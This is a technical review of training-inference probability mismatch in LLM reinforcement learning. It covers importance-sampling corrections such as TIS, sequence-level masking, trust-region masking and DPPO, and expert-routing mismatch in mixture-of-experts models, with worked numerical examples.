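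Their plots compare the probabilities from the two engines for this model and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The differences were much larger in the 32-billion-parameter model. For some tokens vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0, the largest possible difference.

Ordinary rounding of the logits cannot produce a gap that large. For a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.01, its logit must fall by about 9.2 relative to the others, which is more than 70 BF16 steps for logits between 16 and 32. Wu and Xu found a shift of at most 0.85 between FP32 and BF16 with fused attention. Either errors grew greatly as they passed through the network, or something other than rounding was involved.

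Yao and colleagues first suspected vLLM and patched it in two places. One patch made vLLM return the probabilities it had actually sampled from, without changing the sampling itself. An inference engine can adjust the model's probabilities before it draws a token, for example by dividing the logits by a temperature, and the V1 version of vLLM had no direct way to return the adjusted values. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and one has a logit 1 higher than the other. The likelier token's unadjusted probability is 0.73, but at a temperature of 0.5 the sampler picks it with probability 0.88. A trainer that receives 0.73 has the wrong value for q, even if it computes the same logits as vLLM.

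The other patch computed vLLM's output layer in FP32, much as MiniMax had done. Wang (2026) reports in *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch*, a set of slides reviewing this work, that vLLM's output layer used a different precision from the one in Hugging Face's Transformers. Users had also noticed differences between the two libraries' logprobs. In the vLLM forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, one user reported a relative error below 1% in FP32 and suspected either the kernels or the difference between generating a text token by token and scoring it in one pass.

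Yao (2025) summed up the patches' effect as "It helps, but the gap still exists" in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, the slides for a talk on 27 August. Yao attributes the remaining gap to differences in how the engines calculate and how they divide the model among GPUs, which cause errors that propagate through the network. An FP32 output layer cannot undo differences that arise before it.

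By November, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had investigated what makes the gap larger, in an extended version of the slides. They recorded the mean and the largest mismatch in each response to the first 512 problems of the DAPO training set. The largest mismatch was greater when the two engines differed more in how they divided the model among GPUs, and when responses were longer. Some of the effect of length must be statistical, because the largest of 10,000 values tends to exceed the largest of 1,000 even if the engines are equally accurate throughout. Changing only the sampler did not remove the gap, which counts against the early suspicion that vLLM was the root cause.

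### Capping the mismatch ratio

Yao and colleagues could not eliminate the mismatch between the engines, so they corrected the gradient for it. Their method, truncated importance sampling (TIS), is named after a statistical technique that Edward Ionides described in 2008. The method follows from the importance-sampling identity in a few lines.

Take one position in a response and hold the text before it fixed. Let A(v) be the advantage that goes with choosing token v there. The trainer needs

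Σ p(v) · A(v) ∇log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The sampler supplies tokens at the rate q(v), so plain averaging replaces p(v) with q(v). Multiplying each sampled token by k = p(v)/q(v) cancels q(v) and restores the sum. TIS uses the smaller of k and a constant C instead:

Σ q(v) · min(p(v)/q(v), C) · A(v) ∇log p(v) = Σ min(p(v), C·q(v)) · A(v) ∇log p(v).

On the right-hand side, a token has the correct weight if its trainer probability is at most C times its sampler probability q(v). Otherwise, it counts as if its trainer probability were only C·q(v).

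Suppose a token has p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, and C is 2. Its ratio k is 3, so TIS caps its weight at 2. In 1,000 draws at this position, the sampler picks the token about 100 times, where the trainer would have picked it about 300 times. With a weight of 2, the 100 draws count as 200, which makes up half of the shortfall.

To see the effect on training, suppose there is only one other token, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, and both choices have an advantage of 1. Neither choice is better, so the average update should be zero. The derivative of log p with respect to the first token's logit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when the sampler draws that token and −0.3 when it draws the other.

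| Weighting | Weight of the first token | Draws it counts as, per 1,000 | Average update to its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | −0.20 |
| TIS with C = 2 | 2 | 200 | −0.07 |
| Full ratio k | 3 | 300 | 0 |

The second token's ratio of 0.78 is below the cap, so TIS weights it correctly. The remaining error of −0.07 comes entirely from capping the first token's ratio.

The cap limits noise. A token with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001 has a ratio of 100. It is drawn about once in 1,000 times, and the full ratio then gives it as much weight as 100 tokens with a ratio of 1. A batch with two such draws gives a very different gradient from a batch with none. With C = 2, each of these draws has a weight of 2 instead of 100.

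TIS sets no lower limit on the ratio, and the tokens to which the 32-billion-parameter model's two engines gave nearly opposite probabilities show why small ratios matter too. If a token has a probability near 1 in the sampler and near 0 in the trainer, the sampler draws it almost every time. The derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, where p is the trainer's probability, so it is close to its maximum of 1. Uncorrected training therefore makes nearly the largest possible adjustment for a token that sampling from the trainer's distribution would almost never produce. TIS gives the token a weight close to 0, whatever the value of C, which nearly removes it from the gradient.

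### Where the factor enters PPO and GRPO

The derivation so far covers a plain policy gradient. In PPO and GRPO there is already a ratio in the objective, the update ratio r, and it is easy to assume that this ratio takes care of the mismatch. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in a post of 11 August about running the sampler at lower precision, wrote out the objective in a way that locates the error. With recomputation, both probabilities in r come from the trainer. The mismatch affects the average around the clipped term, which ought to run over tokens drawn from the trainer's old distribution but runs over tokens from the sampler. The correction therefore belongs outside the clipped term:

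E_q[ min(k, C) · min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ].

For GRPO the formula is the same, with the advantage calculated from the group of responses.

The mismatch ratio k stays constant during training on a batch, while the update ratio r changes with every step. For the token with p = 0.3 and a positive advantage, clipping at 1.2 takes effect once training raises the trainer's probability to 0.36. TIS doubles the token's gradient until then but does not change the probability at which clipping starts.

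Yao compares TIS with three alternatives. "Recompute" leaves out the correction. "Vanilla-IS" multiplies the clipped term by the full ratio k. "PPO-IS" is bypass, which clips the product r × k. The table gives each method's weight for the example token at the first training step, when r is 1, with the usual clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2.

| Method | Factor outside the clipped term | Ratio inside it | Weight if A is positive | Weight if A is negative |
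|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | none | r | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-IS | none | r × k | 0 | 3 |
| Vanilla-IS | k | r | 3 | 3 |
| TIS | min(k, C) | r | 2 | 2 |

PPO-IS treats good and bad outcomes differently. If the token belonged to a successful response, clipping removes it before the weights have moved, as in the earlier bypass example. If the response failed, PPO uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms, which is the unclipped one, so the token keeps its full weight of 3. When k is small, clipping acts too late. For a token with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the combined ratio starts at 0.5, so training can raise the trainer's probability by a factor of 2.4 before the clip at 1.2 stops it. This fits the objection in the slides that PPO-IS can leave the trust region, the range within which PPO is meant to keep each update.

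### Training with and without the correction

In the 32-billion-parameter DAPO run, adding TIS improved performance over ordinary training with recomputation. Yao also reports that TIS did not always help the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose engines differed less, though it did no harm. The mismatch seemed to have little effect when PPO trained the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. A large model is therefore not enough to make the mismatch harmful. The two 32-billion-parameter runs differed in more than one respect, so the difficulty of the task, the length of the responses or the choice of algorithm may matter.

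The group compared TIS with the other placements of the ratio by training the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO on GSM8K. It concluded in the slides that "Only TIS works consistently" and linked the failure of recomputation to entropy collapse, in which a model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens and it stops sampling alternatives. Vanilla-IS failed because very large ratios amplified the noise in the gradient. The largest probability difference in this setting was about 0.4 in normal training and about 1.0 when the sampler ran in the 8-bit INT8 format, which the group used as a stress test for TIS.

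One small model on easy problems is weak evidence for ruling out the other methods in general, and the later ScaleRL experiments suggest that one of them, PPO-IS, can work. Khatri and colleagues define their ratio with the sampler's old probability in the denominator, as in PPO-IS. When they used a DAPO loss with this clipped ratio in the complete ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a similar ceiling to the one it reached with the capped ratio, though it learned somewhat more slowly per unit of compute. The full recipe also used FP32 logits, which should have kept most values of k closer to 1, so PPO-IS may work only when the engines nearly agree.

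The capped loss in ScaleRL is CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* had introduced alongside its FP32 output layer. CISPO resembles TIS in that it multiplies a REINFORCE-style gradient by a capped importance ratio, but MiniMax designed it for a different problem. Its trainer made 16 updates on each batch, and after the first update PPO-style clipping was removing rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. MiniMax capped the update ratio r. Khatri and colleagues extended the cap to r × k, so that it covers policy updates, mismatch, and the policy lag in their asynchronous system. TIS keeps k separate, so it can correct for the mismatch and still use PPO's clipping to limit the updates.

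By 22 August, 17 days after first publication, the post listed verl, OpenRLHF, slime and SkyRL among the training libraries that had built in TIS. The work also became a NeurIPS workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025). Its abstract reports that TIS improves ordinary BF16 training and preserves performance when the sampler uses 8-bit numbers. The abstract states the BF16 benefit with less qualification than the slides, which show that it varied with the model and the task.

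### Remaining bias and the cost of recomputation

Capping the ratio leaves a bias. Across all tokens at a position, the missing part of the gradient is

Σ (p(v) − C·q(v)) · A(v) ∇log p(v),

where the sum runs over tokens with p(v) greater than C·q(v). A larger C makes this sum smaller and the gradient noisier. *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges the same trade-off for CISPO, whose gradient it calls slightly biased. The bias also falls on a particular kind of token, namely those that the sampler chooses much less often than the trainer would. TIS does nothing to bring the two engines closer together either, so the mismatch can keep growing during training while the correction hides some of its effects.

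Another objection is that calculating k can require extra computation. The calculation uses the trainer's own probabilities at the old weights. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the forward pass of that update provides them. If it makes several, the weights have changed by the second update, so the trainer has to score the whole batch before the first update. This extra pass makes up about a quarter of the trainer's work, in line with the estimate by Qi and colleagues.

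Recomputation takes a smaller share of total training time. Liu and colleagues found that rollout generation took about 70% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter DAPO run. If the trainer's work filled the remaining 30%, recomputation would take about 7.5% of the total. Libraries such as verl and OpenRLHF were already recomputing these probabilities for PPO, so TIS added almost no overhead. The recomputation time matters more to anyone who would rather use bypass and skip the pass, but without the trainer's old probabilities they cannot separate k from r after the first update.

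The most far-reaching objection to TIS is that it doesn't correct for mismatch in the text before each token. Its derivation held that text fixed, but the sampler generated it too. Suppose the sampler produces a certain opening with probability 0.2, while the trainer would produce it with probability 0.1. The opening then appears twice as often as it should. TIS weights each later token only by that token's own ratio, so everything after the opening counts twice as much as it should, even if the engines assign the same probabilities from then on. The text after each token also comes from the sampler and affects the reward. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response.

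Li and Liu later calculated an upper limit on this error, the bias of token-level weights. The limit grows with the largest mismatch at any one token and with the square of the response length. They consider the bias tolerable when the two distributions differ only because of training updates, since clipping can control that difference. They expect it to make training prone to collapse when the engines themselves compute very different probabilities. Weighting whole responses removes the bias, but the variance can then grow exponentially with length.

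## Explaining sudden collapse and correcting whole responses, September to December 2025

Token-level TIS treats the text before each token as if the trainer had produced it. Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance published *When Speed Kills Stability* on 17 September 2025. They describe training runs that failed outright and argue that the correction has to cover the whole response.

### Runs that improved and then collapsed

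The group was training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems using a tool. The model writes part of an answer, calls the tool, reads its output and continues, often over several turns. In all four of the group's GRPO runs, training went well for a while, then the gradient suddenly became enormous and the model collapsed. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 to each of 64 prompts. The trainer made one update per batch in the on-policy runs and four in the off-policy ones.

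Neither PPO's clipping nor out-of-date rollouts could explain the on-policy failures. With one update per batch, the update ratio r is 1 for every token, so clipping never takes effect, and every rollout comes from the current policy. The usual remedies had not helped, and the group began to suspect the numerical mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer.

Their explanation is a feedback loop. A model samples unlikely tokens more often when it continues unfamiliar text. The engines' probabilities differ most for these tokens, which also produce the largest gradients. The resulting updates are large and partly wrong, so they damage the weights and make the model sample unlikely tokens even more often. This loop could stay weak for a long time before growing rapidly, which would fit the sudden collapses.

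Tool output strengthens the loop because it is often unlike anything the model would write. The trainer does not teach the model to produce this output, but every later token depends on it. Long reasoning can have a similar effect if it leads the model into unfamiliar contexts. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that the errors on rare tokens are systematically biased, so they accumulate over a response instead of cancelling out.

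The type of GPU also mattered. *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a blog post that summarises this study and related work, gives these ranges for the KL divergence between the engines:

| GPU | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

The highest value is 2,000 times the lowest. The four failed runs used L20 cards, and training became more stable when the group moved a run from L20 to H20 cards. This change is better evidence that mismatch causes collapse than a graph in which mismatch and gradient rise together, because collapse could also increase the mismatch. It still does not isolate the effect of mismatch, because changing the GPU also changes the trainer's arithmetic.

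*Beyond Precision* (2026) supports the idea that the mismatch depends on the state of the model. It reports that the mismatch varies in size with the weights and that smaller updates can keep it down. The ByteDance group has since revised its own account. According to a notice on the original post, the maintained version limits each claim to the runs that support it and corrects several derivations and readings of figures.

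### Bias and variance

The group followed the study with a three-part series on the theory. In the first part, Li and Liu (2025) ask how much one training step can be expected to improve the reward. Let g be the true gradient, b the bias of the estimate and V its variance. If M limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, a step of size η improves the expected reward by at least

η g·(g + b) − (M η²/2) (‖g + b‖² + V).

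If the bias points against the true gradient and is large enough, the first term becomes negative, and no step size helps. High variance hurts training through the last term. A small enough η limits that term, but training then becomes very slow.

Li and Liu measure the bias with total variation, which is half the sum of |p(v) − q(v)| over all tokens, and the variance with the chi-squared divergence. The two measures can rank the same pair of mismatches in opposite orders. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 in the trainer and 0.0001 in the sampler, and one other token has the remaining probability. The total variation is 0.0099, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.98, which roughly halves the effective sample size. If the two tokens instead have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 in one engine and 0.55 and 0.45 in the other, the total variation is about ten times larger, at 0.1, but the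 chi-squared divergence is only 0.04.

The second part of the series derives the limit on the bias of token-level weights. In a response of T tokens, each token's weight leaves out the ratios of the other T − 1 tokens. If the total variation at any position is at most Δ, each missing ratio can add an error of order Δ to that token's term in the gradient. There are T such terms, so the total error can be of order T(T − 1)Δ, or roughly T²Δ. This is a worst case, and errors with random signs would grow more slowly.

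Li and Liu then consider the exact ratio for the whole response, which is unbiased but has high variance. If each position has a chi-squared divergence of χ², the mean squared weight of a response of T tokens can grow as (1 + χ²)^T. With χ² = 0.001, this is about 2.7 at 1,000 tokens and 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. At that longer length, a batch of 1,024 responses would usually contain almost no useful information about the gradient.

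### Capping or dropping a whole response

The group's remedy is to calculate the ratio for the whole response and then limit it. Let K(y) be the product of the mismatch ratios of all the tokens in response y,

K(y) = k₁ × k₂ × … × k_T = p(y)/q(y).

Sequence-level TIS caps this product at a constant C:

E_q[ min(K(y), C) · A(y) ∇log p(y) ].

Sequence-level MIS drops any response whose product exceeds C:

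E_q[ K(y) · 1{K(y) ≤ C} · A(y) ∇log p(y) ].

The factor 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. These formulas assume one update per batch. If there are more, the current trainer probability can replace the old one in the ratio. Li's documentation for verl also describes pure rejection, which gives every response that passes the test a weight of 1.

For example, a response of 4,000 tokens might have token log-ratios δ of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 at three uncertain positions, and log-ratios that add up to 0.2 across the other 3,997. The total is 1.4, so K is e^1.4, or about 4.06. With C = 2, the methods weight the tokens as follows.

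| Method | Three uncertain tokens | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level TIS | 1.65, 1.49 and 1.35 | about 1 |
| Exact sequence ratio | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Sequence-level TIS | 2 | 2 |
| Sequence-level MIS | 0 | 0 |

If the total were 0.6 instead of 1.4, K would be 1.82, and both sequence-level methods would give every token that weight. The MIS weight rises to 2 as the total approaches 0.69 and drops to 0 just above that.

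An extreme ratio can mean that the trainer really would produce the response more often, in which case dropping the response wastes one of the most informative samples. It can also come from a numerical fault, and then even a weight of 2 is too much. Li's documentation therefore recommends capping (TIS) for clean data with moderate mismatch and dropping (MIS) when the mismatch is severe. In the ByteDance experiments, MIS did better than TIS, according to *LLM-RL Training Stability*.

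Qi, Liu and colleagues tested token-level TIS and sequence-level MIS in their October paper on FP16. With BF16 engines, token-level TIS delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Sequence-level MIS kept training stable, but they said it learned slowly and attributed this to the high variance of the product of many per-token ratios.

Limiting the weights may also slow learning. At the divergence Ke and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a typical response of 8,000 tokens has a weight below 0.01. TIS caps the few huge weights that would raise the average to 1, and MIS removes them, so the average falls and the updates shrink. The verl library can rescale the weights in each batch to average 1, which restores the size of the updates but not the lost information.

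MIS also penalises length. Small differences of the same sign add up, so a long response can exceed C even when its tokens match as well as those of a short one. Li warns that a model trained this way may learn mainly from short, shallow answers. The alternative in verl is to test the geometric mean of the token ratios,

K(y)^(1/T),

and keep a response only if this value lies within narrow bounds, typically 0.999 and 1.001. The example response has a geometric mean of 1.00035, so it passes. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2 among the models whose developers adopted geometric masking.

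Bounds this narrow need to be set for the hardware. The divergences reported for L20 cards correspond to typical geometric means between 0.990 and 0.999, so the standard test would reject most responses generated on them. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. If one token in a 10,000-token response has a δ of −7, meaning its two probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,100, and all the other tokens match exactly, the geometric mean falls only to 0.9993.

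### The token-level objective as an approximation

In December, Alibaba's Qwen team offered a partial defence of token-level weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, start from the ratio between the trainer's current probability and the sampler's old one. For each token this ratio is k × r, the mismatch ratio times the update ratio. They write it as 1 + x, where x is small if the two distributions are close. The ratio for the whole response is then

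(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x_T) = 1 + Σ x_t + products of two or more x's.

If the products are small enough to ignore, only 1 + Σ x_t remains. Its gradient is

Σ k_t r_t ∇log p(y_t),

which is exactly the gradient with token-level weights. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one. It holds only while k and r are both close to 1, so it needs a small mismatch and nearly current rollouts at the same time.

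How small x must be for the approximation to hold depends on the length of the response. If x is 0.01 at each of 10 tokens, the exact ratio is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.10. Over 1,000 tokens, the exact ratio is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. If half of the 1,000 values are −0.01 instead, the positive and negative values mostly cancel, so the exact ratio is 0.95 and the approximation is 1. The terms that Zheng and colleagues leave out are the source of Li and Liu's T² bias, so the two groups agree on the mathematics but differ over whether those terms are small in real training.

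Zheng and colleagues tested this on 4,096 mathematics problems with a mixture-of-experts model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They ran the sampler in FP8, an 8-bit format, and the trainer in BF16 to make the mismatch large. Responses could reach 32,768 tokens. The algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with the token weight k × r capped at 5, a group mean as the baseline, and PPO-style clipping of r. The experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total.

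With one update per batch, r is 1 and the weight corrects only for the mismatch. In this setting, MiniRL was the most stable method and reached the highest accuracy on 90 competition problems. When the team removed only the weight, training collapsed quickly and the model's entropy dropped sharply. This comparison separates the effect of the correction from that of policy lag, which was not possible with the ByteDance failures. However, the FP8 sampler made the mismatch unusually large. Dividing each response's gradient by its length, as GRPO does, left training stable but lowered the accuracy. The team attributes the lower accuracy to the division breaking the first-order approximation.

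The team also split larger batches into two, four or eight pieces and made one update on each. Training was then stable only with both clipping and expert replay, in which the trainer reuses recorded choices of experts. With one update per batch, replay reduced the mismatch but did not raise accuracy, and it did not prevent collapse without the token weight. Stable runs reached similar peak accuracy whether they made one update per batch or several.

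These results show that token-level weights can be enough even with a low-precision sampler and long responses. The neglected terms may not have been small, though, since the team did not compare the token-level gradient with the exact one.

### Trust-region masking

The size of the neglected terms is the subject of Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They work with an older idea from reinforcement learning, the trust region, which is the range around the sampling distribution where samples still predict the effect of an update reliably. Token-level weights give a predicted improvement L in the expected reward. The real improvement is

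J(p) − J(q) = L + error.

If theory guarantees that the error is at most B in size, an update with L greater than B must improve the model.

The error at each position depends on how much the engines differ there and on how much their distributions of preceding texts differ. The classical bound lets the second difference grow in proportion to the number of earlier tokens. Adding up the positions gives

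2T(T − 1)ε²,

where ε is the largest total variation at any token. Li and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by measuring the difference in preceding texts through the KL divergence, which adds up exactly from token to token. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so this part of the error grows only with the square root of the position. Their "mixed" bounds use the divergence of the whole response instead, which is the same for every position.

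The table's values for 4,096 tokens assume a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token and 0.01 for the whole response. The last row also assumes a total variation of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response.

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| KL at each position | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Mixed, KL | T | 8.2 |
| Mixed, total variation | T | 4.1 |

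The best bound is 409 times smaller than the classical one but still too large to be informative. It guarantees improvement only if the predicted improvement exceeds 4.1, while rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no update can improve the expected reward by more than 1. The second bound in the table would fall below 1 only if the largest KL divergence at any token were below about 0.000003.

The paper also assumes much smaller divergences than those measured. Ke and colleagues' average of 0.00065 per token adds up to 2.7 over 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.01 in the example. Even if that divergence were spread evenly, the KL-based bounds would be above 200. At this length, the paper's own numbers do not support its description of its guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses.

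Its practical method, trust-region masking, compares the two engines' full distributions at every position and drops a response if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any of them. A variant uses the average over the response. The full comparison needs a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per value, the sampler's distributions for one 4,096-token response take up about 1.2 gigabytes. When the full distributions are not available, Li and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence from the sampled tokens' probabilities.

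Li and colleagues argue that dropping single tokens is not enough, because it leaves the difference between the engines unchanged. The paper acknowledges that dropping whole responses doesn't change it either. The guarantee holds only if every possible response meets the threshold, in which case the mask removes nothing. When some responses fail, masking can still protect training from the worst gradients. The share of accepted responses shows whether it is plausible to assume that all of them meet the threshold, and the paper recommends keeping that share above 70%. Long responses fail more often because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold, though the paper proposes variants that adjust for length.

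One of the paper's examples inverts the importance ratio. It gives a ratio of about 900 for a token with a probability of 0.9 in the sampler and 0.001 in the trainer. By the paper's definition, the ratio is about 0.001, which almost removes the token from the gradient. A ratio near 900 requires a token that the sampler hardly ever draws.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with vLLM and FSDP. The gap between the engines was wider with ordinary PPO clipping than with token-level weights alone. Masking kept the gap small with a limit of either 0.05 on the maximum at any token or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together, which suggests that isolated large errors and accumulated small ones both matter. At the threshold of 0.05, the bound that uses only the per-token maximum is about 2,600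 for 4,096 tokens. The theory therefore gives a reason to try masking but does not explain why these runs stayed stable.

### Limiting changes in probability

In February 2026, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returned to limits on single tokens but changed what the limit measures. PPO clips the ratio of two probabilities, which is a poor measure of how much probability has moved. If a token goes from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 0.1% of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but PPO does not clip it because the ratio, 0.81, is just inside the usual lower bound of 0.8.

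Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) stops the gradient for a token when the update would push the trainer's probability further from the sampler's and the divergence between the two distributions exceeds a threshold. The simplest version estimates the total variation from the sampled token alone, as the absolute difference between its probabilities in the trainer and the sampler. A version that also tracked the sampler's 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

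Qi and colleagues prove two limits on the error for rewards of size at most 1, the classical 2T(T − 1)ε² and four times the total variation summed over the response. At 4,096 tokens, the first is below 1 only if ε is below 0.00017, and the second only if the average total variation per token is below 0.00006. With the 0.005 from Li and colleagues' example, the limits could be as high as 839 and 82. DPPO does not enforce either limit, since stopping a token's gradient does not bring the two distributions closer.

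Qi and colleagues tested DPPO and other methods by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close. Token-level importance sampling without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch grew, and so did MiniRL, which clips against the trainer's recomputed probabilities. DPPO also collapsed when they changed it to measure divergence from the recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's. They conclude that the trust region has to be measured from the sampler's probabilities, which also makes recomputation unnecessary.

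They then looked for the smallest intervention that would stabilise plain importance sampling. They only needed to block updates to tokens from unsuccessful responses when the trainer's probability was at least 0.5 below the sampler's. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. At most 0.5% of updates fell into the harmful group. Importance weights shrink these updates but do not remove them. A token with a probability of 0.9 in the sampler and 0.3 in the trainer still has a weight of 0.33, and the negative advantage pushes its probability down further. The 0.5 threshold is nearly 3,000 times the value at which the classical bound becomes informative.

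In the same test, token-level TIS made training less stable. The versions with a cap collapsed earlier than those without one. Qi and colleagues suspect that capping weakens the gradient from rare tokens, which are the most likely to have large ratios. Yao and colleagues, however, found a benefit in their 32-billion-parameter run, and Zheng and colleagues trained stably with a cap of 5. The models, formats and algorithms all differed, so the results don't settle whether capping generally helps.

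DPPO also did well on larger models, outperforming GRPO and CISPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base even when they used expert replay and it did not. However, its threshold applies to each token separately, so many small divergences can accumulate without exceeding it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a divergence budget for the response so far. Each token's divergence counts against the budget, with more weight on early tokens, and the threshold for the next token tightens once earlier tokens have used too much of it.

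## Mixture-of-experts models and the choice of experts, July 2025 to 2026

Mixture-of-experts models have a cause of mismatch that dense models lack: a rounding error can make the trainer use different experts from the sampler.

### How often the engines choose different experts

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, counted these changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128 experts for each token in each of its 48 layers. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, then passed the same text through Megatron with the same weights. About 10% of the routing decisions included a different expert, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. On average, about 6 of a token's 384 expert selections changed.

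The changes were concentrated on certain tokens. The digit "0" averaged 17 changed selections, and "frac", the typesetting command for a fraction, averaged nearly as many. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model's internal values change more sharply when it calculates, which would make the router's choice less stable. The differences also grew with depth for most of the network, as would happen if errors from early layers reached later routers.

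The KL divergence between the engines, estimated with K3, was 0.0015 per token for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. The models differed far more in how often the engines disagreed strongly, with probabilities more than a factor of two apart for about 340 tokens per million in the mixture-of-experts model and 9 per million in the dense one. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the divergence showed no clear trend among dense Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

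In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the logits. Rounding accounted for the many small errors, while large errors became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

### GSPO and the ratio of a whole response

The first remedy dealt mainly with changes in expert choice caused by weight updates. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, reported in July that one gradient update changed roughly 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base activated for the same response. These changes made the update ratio r of single tokens fluctuate so much that GRPO did not converge properly. If that 10% counts individual selections, it is about six times the difference that Ma and colleagues found between engines at identical weights.

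The Qwen team had previously used routing replay, in which the trainer records its own choice of experts at the old weights and reuses it during the updates. Group sequence policy optimisation, or GSPO, was meant to make this unnecessary. It replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response,

s(y) = (p_new(y) / p_old(y))^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) Σ log r_t ),

where T is the number of tokens, p_old is the trainer's probability at the old weights and p_new its probability at the current ones. This is the geometric mean of the update ratios. GSPO clips s instead of r:

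min( s·A, clip(s, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)·A ).

The exponent 1/T keeps a few tokens from dominating the ratio and lets the same bounds serve responses of any length. An average over thousands of tokens changes very little, so the paper sets the bounds at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If five tokens in a successful response of 5,000 double in probability and the rest stay the same, the ratio s rises to 1.0007 and GSPO drops the whole response from the gradient, while GRPO would drop only the five tokens. In the team's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet it learned more from the same amount of computation.

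Zheng and colleagues also claim that GSPO tolerates differences between engines. They argue that the probability of a whole response is much less sensitive to precision than the probabilities of its tokens, so the trainer could use the probabilities logged by the sampler instead of recomputing them. They present this as an intuition and report no test of it.

Ma and colleagues' measurements suggest that bypass would need wider bounds in GSPO or a correction for the mean error. Averaging over a response cancels random errors but leaves their negative mean. With a KL divergence of 0.0015 per token, the average δ is −0.0015, so under bypass a typical response would start with s at about 0.9985, below the lower bound of 0.9997. GSPO would then discard the response if it had failed and keep it if it had succeeded. Even the dense model's KL divergence of 0.00064 is more than twice the 0.0003 that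 the lower bound allows.

GSPO's benefit may come from its clipping rather than its importance weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the weight s while keeping the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is to be expected if the clipping bounds are as tight as in the original GSPO paper, because nearly all unclipped responses then have weights close to 1. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that GSPO does not address the changes in routing and that clipping whole responses can discard useful tokens.

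GSPO's record in practice is good but mixed. Verma reports that GRPO collapsed at step 10 on a mixture-of-experts model that GSPO trained stably. A later GRPO run on the same model stayed stable for all 50 steps, so the failure depended on the recipe or the length of the run. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, GSPO lasted all 180 steps in a setting where GRPO collapsed at step 120, but GSPO collapsed at step 90 on a version of the model fine-tuned for long reasoning.

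### Dropping tokens and responses

Inclusion AI's Ling team developed IcePop for this kind of model and used it to train Ring-1T, which has a trillion parameters and activates about 50 billion of them for each token. The technical report, *Every Step Evolves* (2025), defines a weight that depends on the mismatch ratio k,

M(k) = k if α ≤ k ≤ β, and 0 otherwise,

and multiplies the usual clipped PPO term by it. For Ring-1T, α was 0.5 and β was 5. IcePop is thus a form of masked importance sampling for single tokens, with a lower limit as well as an upper one. It differs from TIS at both ends of the range:

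| Mismatch ratio k | Weight under TIS with C = 2 | Weight under IcePop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |

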